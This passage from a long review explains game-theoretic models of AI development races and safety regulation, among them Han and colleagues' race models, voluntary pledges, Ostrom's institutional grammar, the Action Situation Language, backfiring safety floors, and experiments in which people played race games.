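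In these models, a developer that earns *f* copies one that earns *g* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(*g* − *f*))), where β sets how strongly payoffs guide copying. For example, a developer that earns 30 copies one that earns 60 with a probability of 95 percent at β = 0.1, but only 57 percent, close to chance, at β = 0.01. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random. If this is rare enough, each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. The results are then the shares of time the whole population spends on each strategy.

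### A race in steps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a *W*-step race between two developers. In each round, each developer plays safe or unsafe, which correspond roughly to pacing and racing. Safe play costs *c* and moves the developer forward one step. Unsafe play costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps. The two share a market income of *b* per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie.

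A developer that plays unsafe takes two risks. In each round, it has a fixed probability of being found out and losing that round's income. A disaster may also wipe out everything it has earned, with probability *d* if it always plays unsafe and half of *d* if it does so half the time.

The usual values are *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and *B* = 10,000. Without detection, two safe developers then earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one plays unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, both developers earn more per round when both play unsafe than when both play safe, so the only reason to play safe is the risk of disaster. People played a race with these round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and language models did so in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

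Each developer in the population follows one of three strategies: always safe, never safe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts by acting safely and then copies its rival's previous move.

### Short races

A race is short if the prize is worth far more per step than the market income. With *W* = 100, the prize comes to 100 per step, compared with an income of 4 per round. Leaving out the income and the cost of safety, the average payoffs per round are:

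| | Against an always-safe rival | Against a never-safe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Never safe** | 150(1 − *d*) | 75(1 − *d*) |

The unsafe payoffs start from 150 and 75 because an unsafe developer earns the prize in about 67 rounds instead of 100.

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *d* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 percent. When developers copy each other, safe play is favoured only at much higher risks. In a large population, a strategy is more likely to displace the other if it does better against an even mix of both. Always-safe play does so if 50 is more than 225(1 − *d*), which requires *d* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, the developers would all be better off safe, but unsafe play spreads.

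An early version of the model, in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), shows how sharp the change is. The population spends 81 percent of its time on never-safe play when *d* is 75 percent. When *d* is 90 percent, it spends almost none and splits its time evenly between the two safe strategies.

The dilemma zone contains two games. When *d* is 60 percent, a lone unsafe developer expects 60, more than the 50 from joint safety, so the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Once *d* passes two thirds, the lone unsafe developer expects less than 50, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Copying usually leads to the unsafe equilibrium until *d* reaches 78 percent, and to the safe one above that.

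The thresholds also depend on how much speed a developer gains by skipping safety:

| Speed of unsafe play | Joint safety is better above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% |

Under the assumption that the faster developer always wins the whole prize, even a 10 percent speed gain creates a wide dilemma zone. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption in their model of two states, and letting luck partly decide the winner would probably narrow the zone here too.

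Reciprocity does not help in a short race. A conditionally safe developer falls half a step behind a never-safe rival in the first round, then matches its speed but never catches up, so the rival takes the entire prize. Detection hardly matters either, because a developer caught being unsafe loses at most 2.4 in that round, while the prize is worth about 150 per round to it. To deter unsafe development, a fine would have to put at risk the prize or the speed needed to win it.

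With five developers instead of two, safety spreads only if *d* is above 94 percent. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to take the prize from the rest.

### When unsafe play is better for developers

If *d* is below 33 percent, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. At 10 percent, the unsafe developers get 67.5 each, while the safe ones get 50. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and conclude that enforcing safety there would do harm.

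However, their measure of welfare is the developers' average payoff. If people outside the race lose as much in a disaster as the developer does, the threshold falls from 33 to 17 percent. If they lose 100 times as much, it falls to about 0.3 percent. The innovation zone might be large for a product that could fail and ruin its maker, but it nearly disappears for a technology that could kill many people.

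Han and colleagues test a version in which a disaster also destroys some or all of the rival's earnings. The short-race thresholds stay the same, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost no earnings to destroy. This version still leaves out harm to anyone who isn't competing.

### Long races

With a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and the developers compete mainly for market income. Speed matters less, and a conditionally safe developer loses very little by being exploited once. These are the thresholds for *d* that follow from the formulas of Han and colleagues:

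| Chance of detection per round | Joint safety is better above | Always-safe play spreads above | Conditionally safe play spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 64% | 25% |
| 10% | 49% | 56% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | Any risk | 17% |

Reciprocity can therefore sustain safety without any monitoring. If *d* is 55 percent, developers are better off when they are all safe. Always-safe developers still lose out to unsafe ones, but conditionally safe developers do not. With strong monitoring, always-safe play does better than reciprocity because unsafe rivals lose so much of their income when they are exposed.

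The table also shows the opposite dilemma. If nobody monitors and *d* is 40 percent, conditionally safe play spreads even though two unsafe developers earn 1.2 each and two safe ones earn only 1 each. Han and colleagues conclude that governments may need to encourage risk-taking in long races.

For reciprocity, that conclusion depends on how the model assigns the risk of disaster. A conditionally safe developer that meets a never-safe one plays unsafe in almost every round, but the payoff formula gives it no risk of disaster. If it faced the same risk as its rival, its threshold without monitoring would rise from 25 to 50 percent, the level at which joint safety becomes better. The same would happen if a disaster at one developer also wiped out the other. The conclusion holds up better for strict monitoring, which makes always-safe play spread at risks where developers would earn more without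 it.

### Fines and rewards that change speed

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies penalties and rewards that change developers' speed, since speed decides short races. A safe developer might slow an unsafe one by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, and might help another safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

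Suppose a punisher gives up 1 unit of speed to take 1 unit from an unsafe rival. The punisher stops, while the rival drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and needs 198 rounds to finish. By the paper's formulas, punishers tend to displace never-safe developers once *d* is above about 60 percent, compared with 78 percent for safe developers that do not punish. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both sides, the threshold falls to 33 percent. Punishment that hurts the punisher this much would usually fail in ordinary cooperation games, but it works here because an unsafe developer gains so much from finishing quickly.

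Punishment can work too well when it slows the punisher only a little. If the punisher loses only 0.3 units of speed, it moves at 0.7 while its rival moves at 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. Punishers then spread even in the innovation zone.

Rewards do not have this side effect. A developer that rewards safe partners always does worse than a safe one that accepts rewards without giving any, so rewarders remain rare. They can still displace unsafe developers before giving way to ordinary safe ones, but this makes much difference only if the recipient gains far more speed than the giver loses. If a giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, rewarders tend to displace unsafe developers once *d* is above 44 percent. However, two rewarders then each advance at a speed of 2.5, faster than any unsafe developer, and sharing knowledge or staff may not speed up real labs that much.

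Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is known to be high. This advice assumes that the harm from stifling useful development is significant relative to the harm from a disaster. If outsiders bear most of the damage, uncertainty about the risk is a reason to use penalties as well.

### Pledges that developers may refuse

A penalty on all unsafe play requires a regulator to know which zone a race is in. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a rule that works without this knowledge. Before a short race, each of two developers can sign a pledge to play safe in every round, but the pledge takes effect only if both sign. Signing costs a fixed amount per round. A signatory that plays unsafe is slowed down as punishment, either by its partner, which pays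 to do so, or by an outside institution. Nobody punishes a developer that refuses to sign.

The population contains five strategies:

- **Signs and complies:** plays safe if the other signs and unsafe otherwise, but never punishes.
- **Signs, complies and punishes:** does the same, but also slows a partner that breaks the pledge.
- **Signs and cheats:** plays unsafe whatever it has promised.
- **Refuses and plays unsafe:** takes risks openly.
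- **Refuses and plays safe:** takes precautions without a pledge.

The second strategy drops out when an institution does the punishing.

The pledge closely resembles the one in which a lab paces only if the other lab has signed. A developer that openly refuses cannot exploit a signatory, because the signatory also plays unsafe and both expect 75(1 − *d*). Two signatories that keep their word each get 50, less the cost of signing. If that cost is small, signing is better than open refusal when *d* is above 33 percent and worse when it is below. Joint safety becomes better for the developers at the same threshold, so their own interests lead them to sign when joint safety is better for them and to refuse when it is not.

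Punishment is still needed to deter cheating. When *d* is 60 percent, a developer that signs and then cheats a partner that doesn't retaliate expects a payoff of 60 instead of 50. Han and colleagues find that some cheaters remain when punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheater.

Pledges do better than penalties for all unsafe play in two situations. At low risk, they avoid the over-regulation that efficient penalties cause, because developers who openly take risks can decline to pledge. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, around 60 percent risk, pledges reduce unsafe play under most of the penalty strengths tested, with the clearest advantage when penalties are inefficient. At risks of 75 and 90 percent, safe play dominates under either system. The pattern is similar when an institution imposes the penalties.

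Letting developers refuse the pledge is harmless only if those who refuse bear the risk themselves. Otherwise the pledge has the same membership problem as a treaty. The model also covers only pledges between two developers. In a larger group, signatories would have to decide whether one refusal releases all of them from the pledge.

### Developers with unequal influence

In the models described so far, any developer can meet and copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places always-safe and never-safe developers on a network, where each one races against its neighbours and copies only them. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, the results barely change. In scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many links and most developers have few, unsafe play becomes less common in short races,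 and the dilemma zone shrinks but does not disappear.

Hubs matter because a developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. A hub that does well with safe play earns far more than its neighbours, so they copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of links, the benefit of the network almost disappears. The result therefore depends on large developers profiting from their many connections and small ones imitating them.

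Cimpeanu and colleagues also make some developers play safe permanently, starting with the best connected. In the dilemma zone of a short race, converting these hubs sharply increases safety across the network. In the innovation zone, unsafe play declines more gradually, so a regulator that is unsure of the risk could start with the hubs without reducing innovation much. In long races, hubs prefer unsafe play, even at some risk levels where safety would be better. But making only the largest hub permanently safe, 0.1 percent of the population, is usually enough to turn everyone safe, even where developers would earn more from taking risks.

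This might describe how safety practices spread from large labs to the many firms that follow them. It applies less to the race between the large labs, which all compete with one another and so form an almost fully connected network.

### A strategy that starts unsafe

The finding that reciprocity is useless in short races depends partly on which strategies the model includes. The evolutionary model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds a strategy of playing unsafe in the first round and then copying the rival. The race lasts nine rounds on average and has a prize of 100. When the strategies that developers imitate depend strongly on payoffs, never-safe play is most common at a maximum risk of 10 percent, the new strategy at 60 percent and conditionally safe play at 90 percent.

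The new strategy does well because risk grows with the share of unsafe rounds. Against an always-safe rival, it plays unsafe only once, which keeps it half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, it wins the prize with less than a 7 percent risk of disaster. But when two developers both use this strategy, they start unsafe and copy each other's unsafe play until the end. Reciprocity can therefore spread in a short race without making the race safer, and it supports safety only when the risk is very high.

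Other recent models add more kinds of players. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users decide whether to adopt an AI system and how often to check it, while its creators decide whether to make it safe. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) includes regulators that may or may not enforce the rules. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that Han co-wrote, acknowledges that most race models leave out users' trust and assume that the winner takes everything. If users avoid unsafe products, or if several developers can prosper at once, skipping safety is less attractive than in the short race.

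### Why frontier labs may not fit

Imitation is a reasonable assumption for hundreds of small firms that release products, watch what succeeds and try again. Most of these calculations use populations of 100 or more and describe what happens after many races. Frontier labs are few and can study their rivals, anticipate their moves and negotiate. They may also get only one race to a decisive technology, with no earlier winner to copy.

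The modellers chose the values for the risk of disaster, the speed gained by skipping safety and the length of the race. Han and colleagues built the model because data on the AI race were hard to obtain, and the policy advice changes with these inputs. If *d* were 5 to 10 percent, the range of the survey medians that Gan mentions, the standard short race would fall in the innovation zone and the advice would be not to enforce safety. Counting harm to outsiders equal to ten times the developer's own loss would lower the threshold to 3 percent and reverse that advice.

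## Translating institutional rules into a game

In the models described so far, researchers chose how to represent a pledge, a fine or an inspection. Real agreements consist of written clauses, and two modellers could turn the same clauses into different games. Researchers who study institutions have tried to make this translation systematic.

### Seven types of rule

The political economist Elinor Ostrom compared how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she sorted the rules these communities use into seven types. Each type governs one part of an "action situation", in which people with given roles take actions that jointly produce an outcome. The examples below apply the types to AI.

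| Rule type | What it settles | Example in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Who takes part | Only developers that have signed are members |
| Position | Who holds which role | An accredited body serves as auditor |
| Choice | What each role may or must do | No training run may exceed a compute limit |
| Scope | Which outcomes are allowed | No released model may exceed a set risk score |
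| Aggregation | How separate decisions combine | Two thirds of members must vote to end a pause |
| Information | Who knows or must reveal what | Members report large training runs within a week |
| Payoff | Costs and rewards | A member that breaks the limit pays a fine |

*'Team-in-the-loop'* (2023) uses the same seven types to study how teams work with AI systems. People drafting an agreement can also use the list to check for gaps. If a draft contains limits and fines but no information rule, the modeller has to guess what members know about each other, and the result can depend on that guess. In the two-lab tree at the start, hiding the first lab's move was enough to make joint racing an equilibrium again.

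### The parts of a clause

Crawford and Ostrom also proposed a way to take single clauses apart, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995). Their institutional grammar has five fields. Take the clause "During the pause, member developers must not start a training run above the limit, or else they pay a fine":

- **Attributes**, the people or organisations it applies to: member developers
- **Deontic**, whether the action is required, allowed or forbidden: must not
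- **Aim**, the action or outcome: start a training run above the limit
- **Conditions**, when and where it applies: during the pause
- **Or else**, the consequence of breaking it: they pay a fine

A statement with all five fields is a rule. A statement that lacks only the "or else" is a norm, and one that lacks both the "or else" and the deontic is a shared strategy, such as "member developers train below the limit during the pause". A company's promise that names no consequence is therefore a norm, even if it is firmly worded.

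*Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2022) revises the scheme and adds a second kind of statement, which defines things instead of regulating conduct. An agreement must define "training run", for example, and the wording will matter to a developer that can split one large run into two small ones. *IG Parser* (2025) describes software for marking up both kinds of statement in legal texts.

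Marked-up clauses do not contain enough information to define a game. The "or else" field gives the penalty for a breach but not the probability that it will be imposed, and no field records what a breach is worth to the developer.

### A language that produces game trees

Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022), in *A computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, close part of this gap with the Action Situation Language. A user writes down the agents, the starting conditions and the rules, and a program builds the extensive-form game that follows from them. Every rule has the same form:

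```
rule(situation, type, priority,
     if condition then consequence where [constraints]).
```

The language has four rule types. Boundary rules determine which agents take part, position rules assign them roles, and choice rules specify the actions available to each role. Control rules specify the possible consequences of those actions and the probability of each. They also cover Ostrom's aggregation, scope and payoff rules, since a vote count, a forbidden outcome and a fine can all be written as effects of participants' actions. The language has no counterpart to her information rules.

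The program reads the boundary rules first, then the position rules, and places the starting conditions at the root of the tree. It then uses the choice rules to draw a branch for each available action and the control rules to work out where each combination of actions leads. If a combination can have several consequences, the program adds a chance node. It repeats these steps until it reaches an end condition. The user then assigns payoffs to the endpoints, and a solver works backwards through the tree to find an equilibrium.

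The priority number lets a new rule override an old one. Default rules, which describe the situation without regulation, have priority 0, and regulations have higher numbers. The user can build the game with all rules up to a chosen priority, and can therefore compare the situation with and without a regulation by changing one setting.

Montes and colleagues demonstrate this with a three-round prisoner's dilemma in which joint cooperation gives each player 6 per round and joint defection gives each 3. A lone defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. Under the default rules, both players defect every round and each finish with 9. Adding a priority-1 rule that makes defection unavailable after two defections in a row raises each player's total to 12.

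If two contradictory rules have the same priority, the result can depend on which one the program processes first. Drafters of an AI agreement could create this problem by including a ban on large training runs and an exemption for national security without stating which prevails.

### Two fishers and a spot worth fighting for

The paper's richest example comes from earlier work by Ostrom and others on fisheries. Two fishers, Alice, who is stronger, and Bob, who is faster, leave the shore for one of two fishing spots, worth 10 and 5. If they meet at a spot, each chooses to stay or to move to the other, which lowers that fisher's payoff by 2. If they then meet again, they fight. The winner gets the spot and the loser gets −6.

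Montes and colleagues compare three sets of rules. In their solution for the default rules, just over half of all plays end in a fight. The second set gives a spot to whoever arrives first, which stops the fighting. Both fishers still race to the better spot, and Bob wins 62 percent of the time. Alice races because her expected payoff is 0.38 × 10 + 0.62 × 3 = 5.66, slightly more than the 5 she would get by going straight to the other spot.

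Under the third set of rules, a randomly chosen fisher announces a spot before leaving and is guaranteed that spot. If Bob announces the better spot, Alice would lose any race for it and end up with 3, so she goes directly to the other spot and gets 5. The fishers no longer race, and the announcer has no reason to lie.

The result for the default rules is wrong. Alice wins about 63 percent of fights, so if Bob stays at the better spot, she expects about 4.1 by staying and 3 by moving. If Bob moves, she gets 10 by staying. She should therefore always stay, but in the published solution she moves 18 percent of the time. If Bob knows she will stay, he does better to move, and better still to choose the other spot from the beginning. With the stated payoffs, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the default game has no fighting, because the stronger fisher takes the better spot and the weaker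 one goes to the other.

The tree appears to be correct, so the error is probably in the numerical search for an equilibrium. This error changes the conclusion about the rules. The two fishers together get 15 under the default rules and 13 when the first to arrive keeps the spot, because moving lowers the payoff of the fisher who loses the race. The arrival rule would then prevent no violence and introduce a wasteful race. Researchers who automate the translation from rules to a tree still need to check the solution.

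### Who monitors the monitor?

The second example is the norms game, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986. One player can break a rule to gain 3, and each of the others then loses 1. A monitor has a 60 percent chance of noticing and can then punish the offender. If the monitor does so, the monitor loses 2 and the offender loses 9.

The monitor gains nothing by punishing, so it never does, and the first player breaks the rule. In the metanorms version, a second monitor has a 60 percent chance of noticing that the first failed to punish, and can punish it with the same payoffs. Montes and colleagues find that this does not change the outcome. The second monitor also loses 2 by punishing, so it does not punish either, and the first monitor still has no reason to act.

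The arrangement would work if the last monitor had a reason to act. If the second monitor were certain to punish neglect whenever it noticed, the first would expect to lose 5.4 by looking away and only 2 by punishing, so it would punish. The offender would then expect 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 6 = −2.4 from breaking the rule and would comply. Paying the first monitor slightly more than 2 for each punishment would have the same effect at a lower cost, without the need for a second monitor.

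An AI agreement could have the same problem if its auditor depended on the audited companies for future work. A supervisor for the auditor would help only if the supervisor stood to gain from acting.

### An illustration: a small pause agreement

The agreement in this example is invented, and so are its numbers. It admits only organisations that have signed, gives an accredited body the role of auditor, forbids large training runs at registered data centres, and fines members that carry out large runs in secret. In slightly simplified form, the four clauses are:

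```
rule(pause, boundary, 1,
     if agent(X) then participates(X) where [signed(X)]).

rule(pause, position, 1,
     if participates(X) then role(X, auditor) where [accredited(X)]).

rule(pause, choice, 1,
     if role(X, developer) then ~can(X, registered_large_run) where []).

rule(pause, control, 1,
     if does(X, secret_large_run)
     then [fined(X) withProb 0.25, not_fined(X) withProb 0.75] where []).
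```

Using the membership clause to define the players leaves out any organisation that has not signed, even though it may still be racing. The modeller must either represent that organisation's effect as a fixed risk or include every developer in the game and treat "member" as a role.

The third rule is regimented, meaning it makes the forbidden action impossible. The symbol ~ removes the action, so the tree has no branch for it. Regimentation is realistic only if something stops the run, such as a data centre operator that refuses to host it. The fourth rule is sanctioned, meaning the action stays possible but carries a penalty with some probability.

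The program draws only the actions the user listed, so a ban can look perfect because nobody thought of a way around it. If the description left out secret runs, this agreement would appear to need no fine.

Suppose a secret run is worth 4 more to a developer than complying, and that a developer caught doing it keeps the gain but pays a fine *F*:

```
Developer complies              ->  0
Developer trains in secret
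     chance:  0.25  found       ->  4 - F
              0.75  not found   ->  4
```

The expected payoff from the secret run is 4 − 0.25*F*, so the fine *F* must be at least 16 to deter it. The detection probability is an input here, whereas Gan derived it from the monitoring intensity and the response window.

The clause also has to specify whether a developer that is caught keeps its gain. In one of Montes and colleagues' penalty templates, the punishment replaces the action's normal result instead of adding to it. If the developer loses the gain when the auditor catches it, perhaps because it has to delete the model, the expected payoff is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25*F*, and a fine of 12 is enough.

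The fourth rule imposes the fine automatically, so the auditor has no choice to make. If the auditor is a player, it needs payoffs for reporting and for keeping quiet. An auditor that reported only half of the secret runs it found would cut the probability that a secret run is fined to 12.5 percent and double the required fine from 16 to 32.

The table adds three clauses that are harder to encode.

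| Clause | Type in the language | Part of the game | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only signatories take part | Boundary | The set of players | Risk from developers outside |
| An accredited body audits members | Position | A player with its own actions | The auditor's payoffs for reporting and for silence |
| No large runs at registered sites | Choice, regimented | A branch removed from the tree | The compute limit |
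| A fine for secret large runs | Control, sanctioned | A chance node and a lower payoff | Value of a breach, detection probability, size of the fine |
| Members disclose their large runs | None | Information sets | How soon others learn of a run |
| Members may leave after giving notice | None | A change of players during the game | Length of notice |
| Developers train with method X | Choice and control | A chance node after training | Probability of each result |

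### Disclosure and withdrawal

The language can represent a move as hidden only while the players are acting simultaneously. Once a round is over, every player knows everything that happened in it. A rival would therefore know about a secret training run by the next round, even if the auditor had missed it, so a duty to disclose would add nothing.

A modeller can work around part of this problem. In the norms game, a choice rule lets the monitor punish an offence only after noticing it. A similar rule could let a developer invoke the agreement's penalties only after the auditor has found a breach. But the developer would still know about an undiscovered breach and could respond in other ways, for example by starting to race too. The language therefore cannot fully represent a breach that goes undetected for a long time, which is central to Gan's model.

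Entry and exit pose a similar problem. The program reads the boundary and position rules once, before play starts, so no developer can join later, withdraw or become an auditor halfway through. A modeller could add a "withdraw" action and make the other rules depend on whether a developer has taken it. This would represent a developer leaving the agreement, but not a new company becoming capable enough to matter in the third year. Montes and colleagues list information rules and changing membership as extensions for future work.

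The language also deliberately omits general principles. Montes and colleagues distinguish regulations, which change the situation people face, from precepts, which guide what people choose within it. A clause such as "members shall give priority to safety" is a precept, so it leaves the game's branches and payoffs unchanged. It could still influence a developer's staff, but the modeller would have to represent that through the developer's preferences.

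### "Train with method X"

A clause that requires a particular training method seems as simple to encode as a ban on large runs. The language treats an obligation as a prohibition on all the alternatives, so a choice rule can remove every other method. The outcome of the training is harder to encode, because a control rule has to specify what the method produces and how likely each result is.

The probabilities in a control rule must add up to one, or the program reports an error and builds no game. Suppose the drafters believe that method X produces a safe model 70 percent of the time and a dangerous one 10 percent of the time, but do not know what happens in the remaining 20 percent. They cannot enter only 0.7 and 0.1. They could add a third result called "unknown" with a probability of 0.2, but they would also have to give it a payoff, which they do not know.

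The program checks only the arithmetic, so it accepts a split of 99 percent safe and 1 percent dangerous as readily as an even split. Both produce a tree with an exact solution.

Uncertainty about the effect of method X is different in kind from uncertainty about a fine. Negotiators choose the size of a fine, and they can estimate the chance of detection by staging mock breaches. Requiring method X does not determine its effect, which depends on how an AI model responds to it, and the model's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line. In a game, the function that gives how much a safety rule lowers the risk is called the safety technology, and the whole value of this clause depends on it.

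In a second invented example, training without method X has a 30 percent chance of a disaster that costs the developer 10, and using the method costs it 1. If the chance of disaster with the method is *q*, the developer gains 1 − 10(0.3 − *q*) by skipping the method, which is the cost saved minus the added expected loss from disaster. If the chance of detection is 25 percent, the fine has to be four times that gain to offset it.

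| Disaster risk with method X | Value of skipping it | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | None |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 30% | 1 | 4 |
| 40% | 2 | 8 |

If the method works well, the developer uses it without being forced. In the third row the method is useless, and in the last it makes a disaster more likely. A developer that knows this has a stronger reason to avoid the method, so enforcing its use takes a larger fine. A negotiator who considered only deterrence would therefore set the heaviest penalty for breaking the most harmful rule. There are ways to reason about a rule when *q* is unknown, but each description in the Action Situation Language needs a definite value of *q*.

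### A safety floor that lowers safety

A rule can have the opposite of its intended effect even when it is encoded correctly and every number in the game is known. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyze a game in which two companies build a product in sequence. A general-purpose developer first invests in a model's performance and safety. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the model for hospitals, then adds its own investment and takes the product to market, and the two share the revenue.

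In the main example, revenue equals final performance plus final safety, and each company gets half. An investment costs the square of its size, so the first small improvement is cheap and later ones cost more. Without regulation, each company invests 0.25 in safety, which brings final safety to 0.5. Each stops at 0.25 because a further small increase would cost as much as the company's half of the revenue it adds.

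Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to sell only products with a safety of at least 0.4. The companies already exceed this, but the rule lets the developer stop investing in safety and leave the specialist to make up the difference. If the developer stops, it earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from safety. If it keeps investing 0.25, it earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. It therefore stops, the specialist does just enough to meet the requirement, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

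The same comparison gives the range of floors that lower safety. With a floor θ, the developer earns 0.5θ by investing nothing, which is more than 0.1875 when θ is above 0.375. A floor on the specialist alone therefore lowers safety if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. The payoffs below include what each company earns from performance.

| Safety floor | Developer's safety investment | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
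|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.3 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0 | 0.6 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

In the last row, regulating both companies doubles safety and makes both better off. Each wanted the other to invest more, but neither could trust a promise to do so. The specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it agreed to, and the developer knows this. The two floors remove that option, so the regulation works as a commitment device for both companies.

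Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever costs are quadratic and each company would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. Letting the companies renegotiate how they share revenue does not remove this problem. A floor on the developer alone never backfires in their model.

In Ostrom's terms, the floor is a choice rule that removes every option below a certain level. The specialist obeys it perfectly, but safety falls because of how another company responds. A reader who checked only the clause would miss this, but would see it after solving the game tree.

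The model describes an ordinary market in which customers pay for safety, and it includes no catastrophe that hurts both companies. It also assumes that the specialist's safety work can fully replace the developer's. If a specialist could not repair a dangerous base model, the developer would have less to gain by leaving the work to others. Laufer and colleagues also note that adapting an AI model can damage earlier safety work, whereas in their model safety can only rise at the second stage. The result gives reason for caution about rules that bind only the last company in the chain, but the figures of 0.375 and 0.5 apply only to this example.

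### Joining games together

A real agreement involves several games. Governments negotiate the rules, developers decide whether to comply, and auditors decide how thoroughly to inspect. A single game tree covering all these decisions quickly becomes too large. Two developers with two options each produce 4 possible outcomes in one round, 64 in three rounds and more than a million in ten.

*Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2021) proposes building large games from smaller ones, as programmers build software from modules. Each small game has defined inputs and outputs. A modeller can arrange games one after another or side by side, or replace one with another that has the same inputs and outputs. One game can also determine which game comes next. Frey and colleagues model policy-making this way, with a first game whose outcome is a second game with the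 chosen rules. A model of an AI treaty could have the same structure, with a negotiation that sets the fine and the detection effort, followed by a game played under those terms.

Frey and colleagues test the approach on irrigation in Nepal, where upstream farmers can take so much water that those downstream get too little. In a version with three farmers and no monitor, the first farmer gets 5 by flooding the field and 2 by taking a fair share. They then add a monitor who, if working, receives a fifth of what the farmers take and imposes a 70 percent penalty on anyone who floods. The last farmer in line now gets 0.5 by flooding and 1.6 by taking a fair share.

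The game then has an equilibrium in which all three farmers practice fair use and the monitor works. The monitor earns 1.2 and spends 1 on the effort, leaving 0.2, so unlike the monitors in the norms game, it has a reason to work. Slightly lower pay would remove that reason. Adding the monitor took only a small change to the modules, whereas a full payoff table would have doubled from 8 outcomes to 16.

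Composition makes large institutions easier to describe and compare, but it doesn't make the resulting games easier to solve. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that a large system of games may have dozens or hundreds of solutions, and their method does not select among them. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) instead uses Ostrom's action situations to structure a game and simulated agents to estimate its payoffs before solving it. This could handle more varied participants than a game tree written by hand, but the payoffs would depend on how closely the simulated agents resembled real participants.

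## Experiments with people and language models playing race games

Researchers have put people and language models in the developers' position, told them the payoffs and recorded what they chose. Domingos and Han recruited 471 people for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time. Each person played one race against a stranger, with both acting as companies developing a technology.

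### The race that people played

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The round payoffs were the same as in the evolutionary race. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Everyone who finished also received a flat £2.

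Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair. At a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had played unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 percent risk.

Two players who always played safe could expect 59 units each. If both players instead always played unsafe, they could expect 61.2 units each at a maximum risk of 10 percent, but only 27.2 at 60 percent and 6.8 at 90 percent.

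Domingos and Han calculate the equilibria of a simplified game with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either safe or unsafe. In equilibrium, players are unsafe in every round when the risk is 10 or 60 percent, and safe in every round when it is 90 percent. From the second round on, people played safe 36 percent of the time at 10 percent risk, and 44 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent risk. They were therefore more careful than the theory predicts at the two lower risks, and much less careful at the highest.

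The equilibrium at 90 percent depends on the rule that losers face no setback. Suppose one player is always unsafe, and the other starts safe and then copies the first. In a nine-round race, the second player finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units, while the winner expects only 11.8. A lab could not protect itself from a catastrophe that hurts everyone by losing the race, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people would behave under a shared risk.

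### What people responded to

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would play safer at 90 percent than at 60, and their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants' choice of gamble before the race did not predict how they played. The experiment could have missed a small difference in safe play between 60 and 90 percent, but not one close to the jump from no safe play to all safe play.

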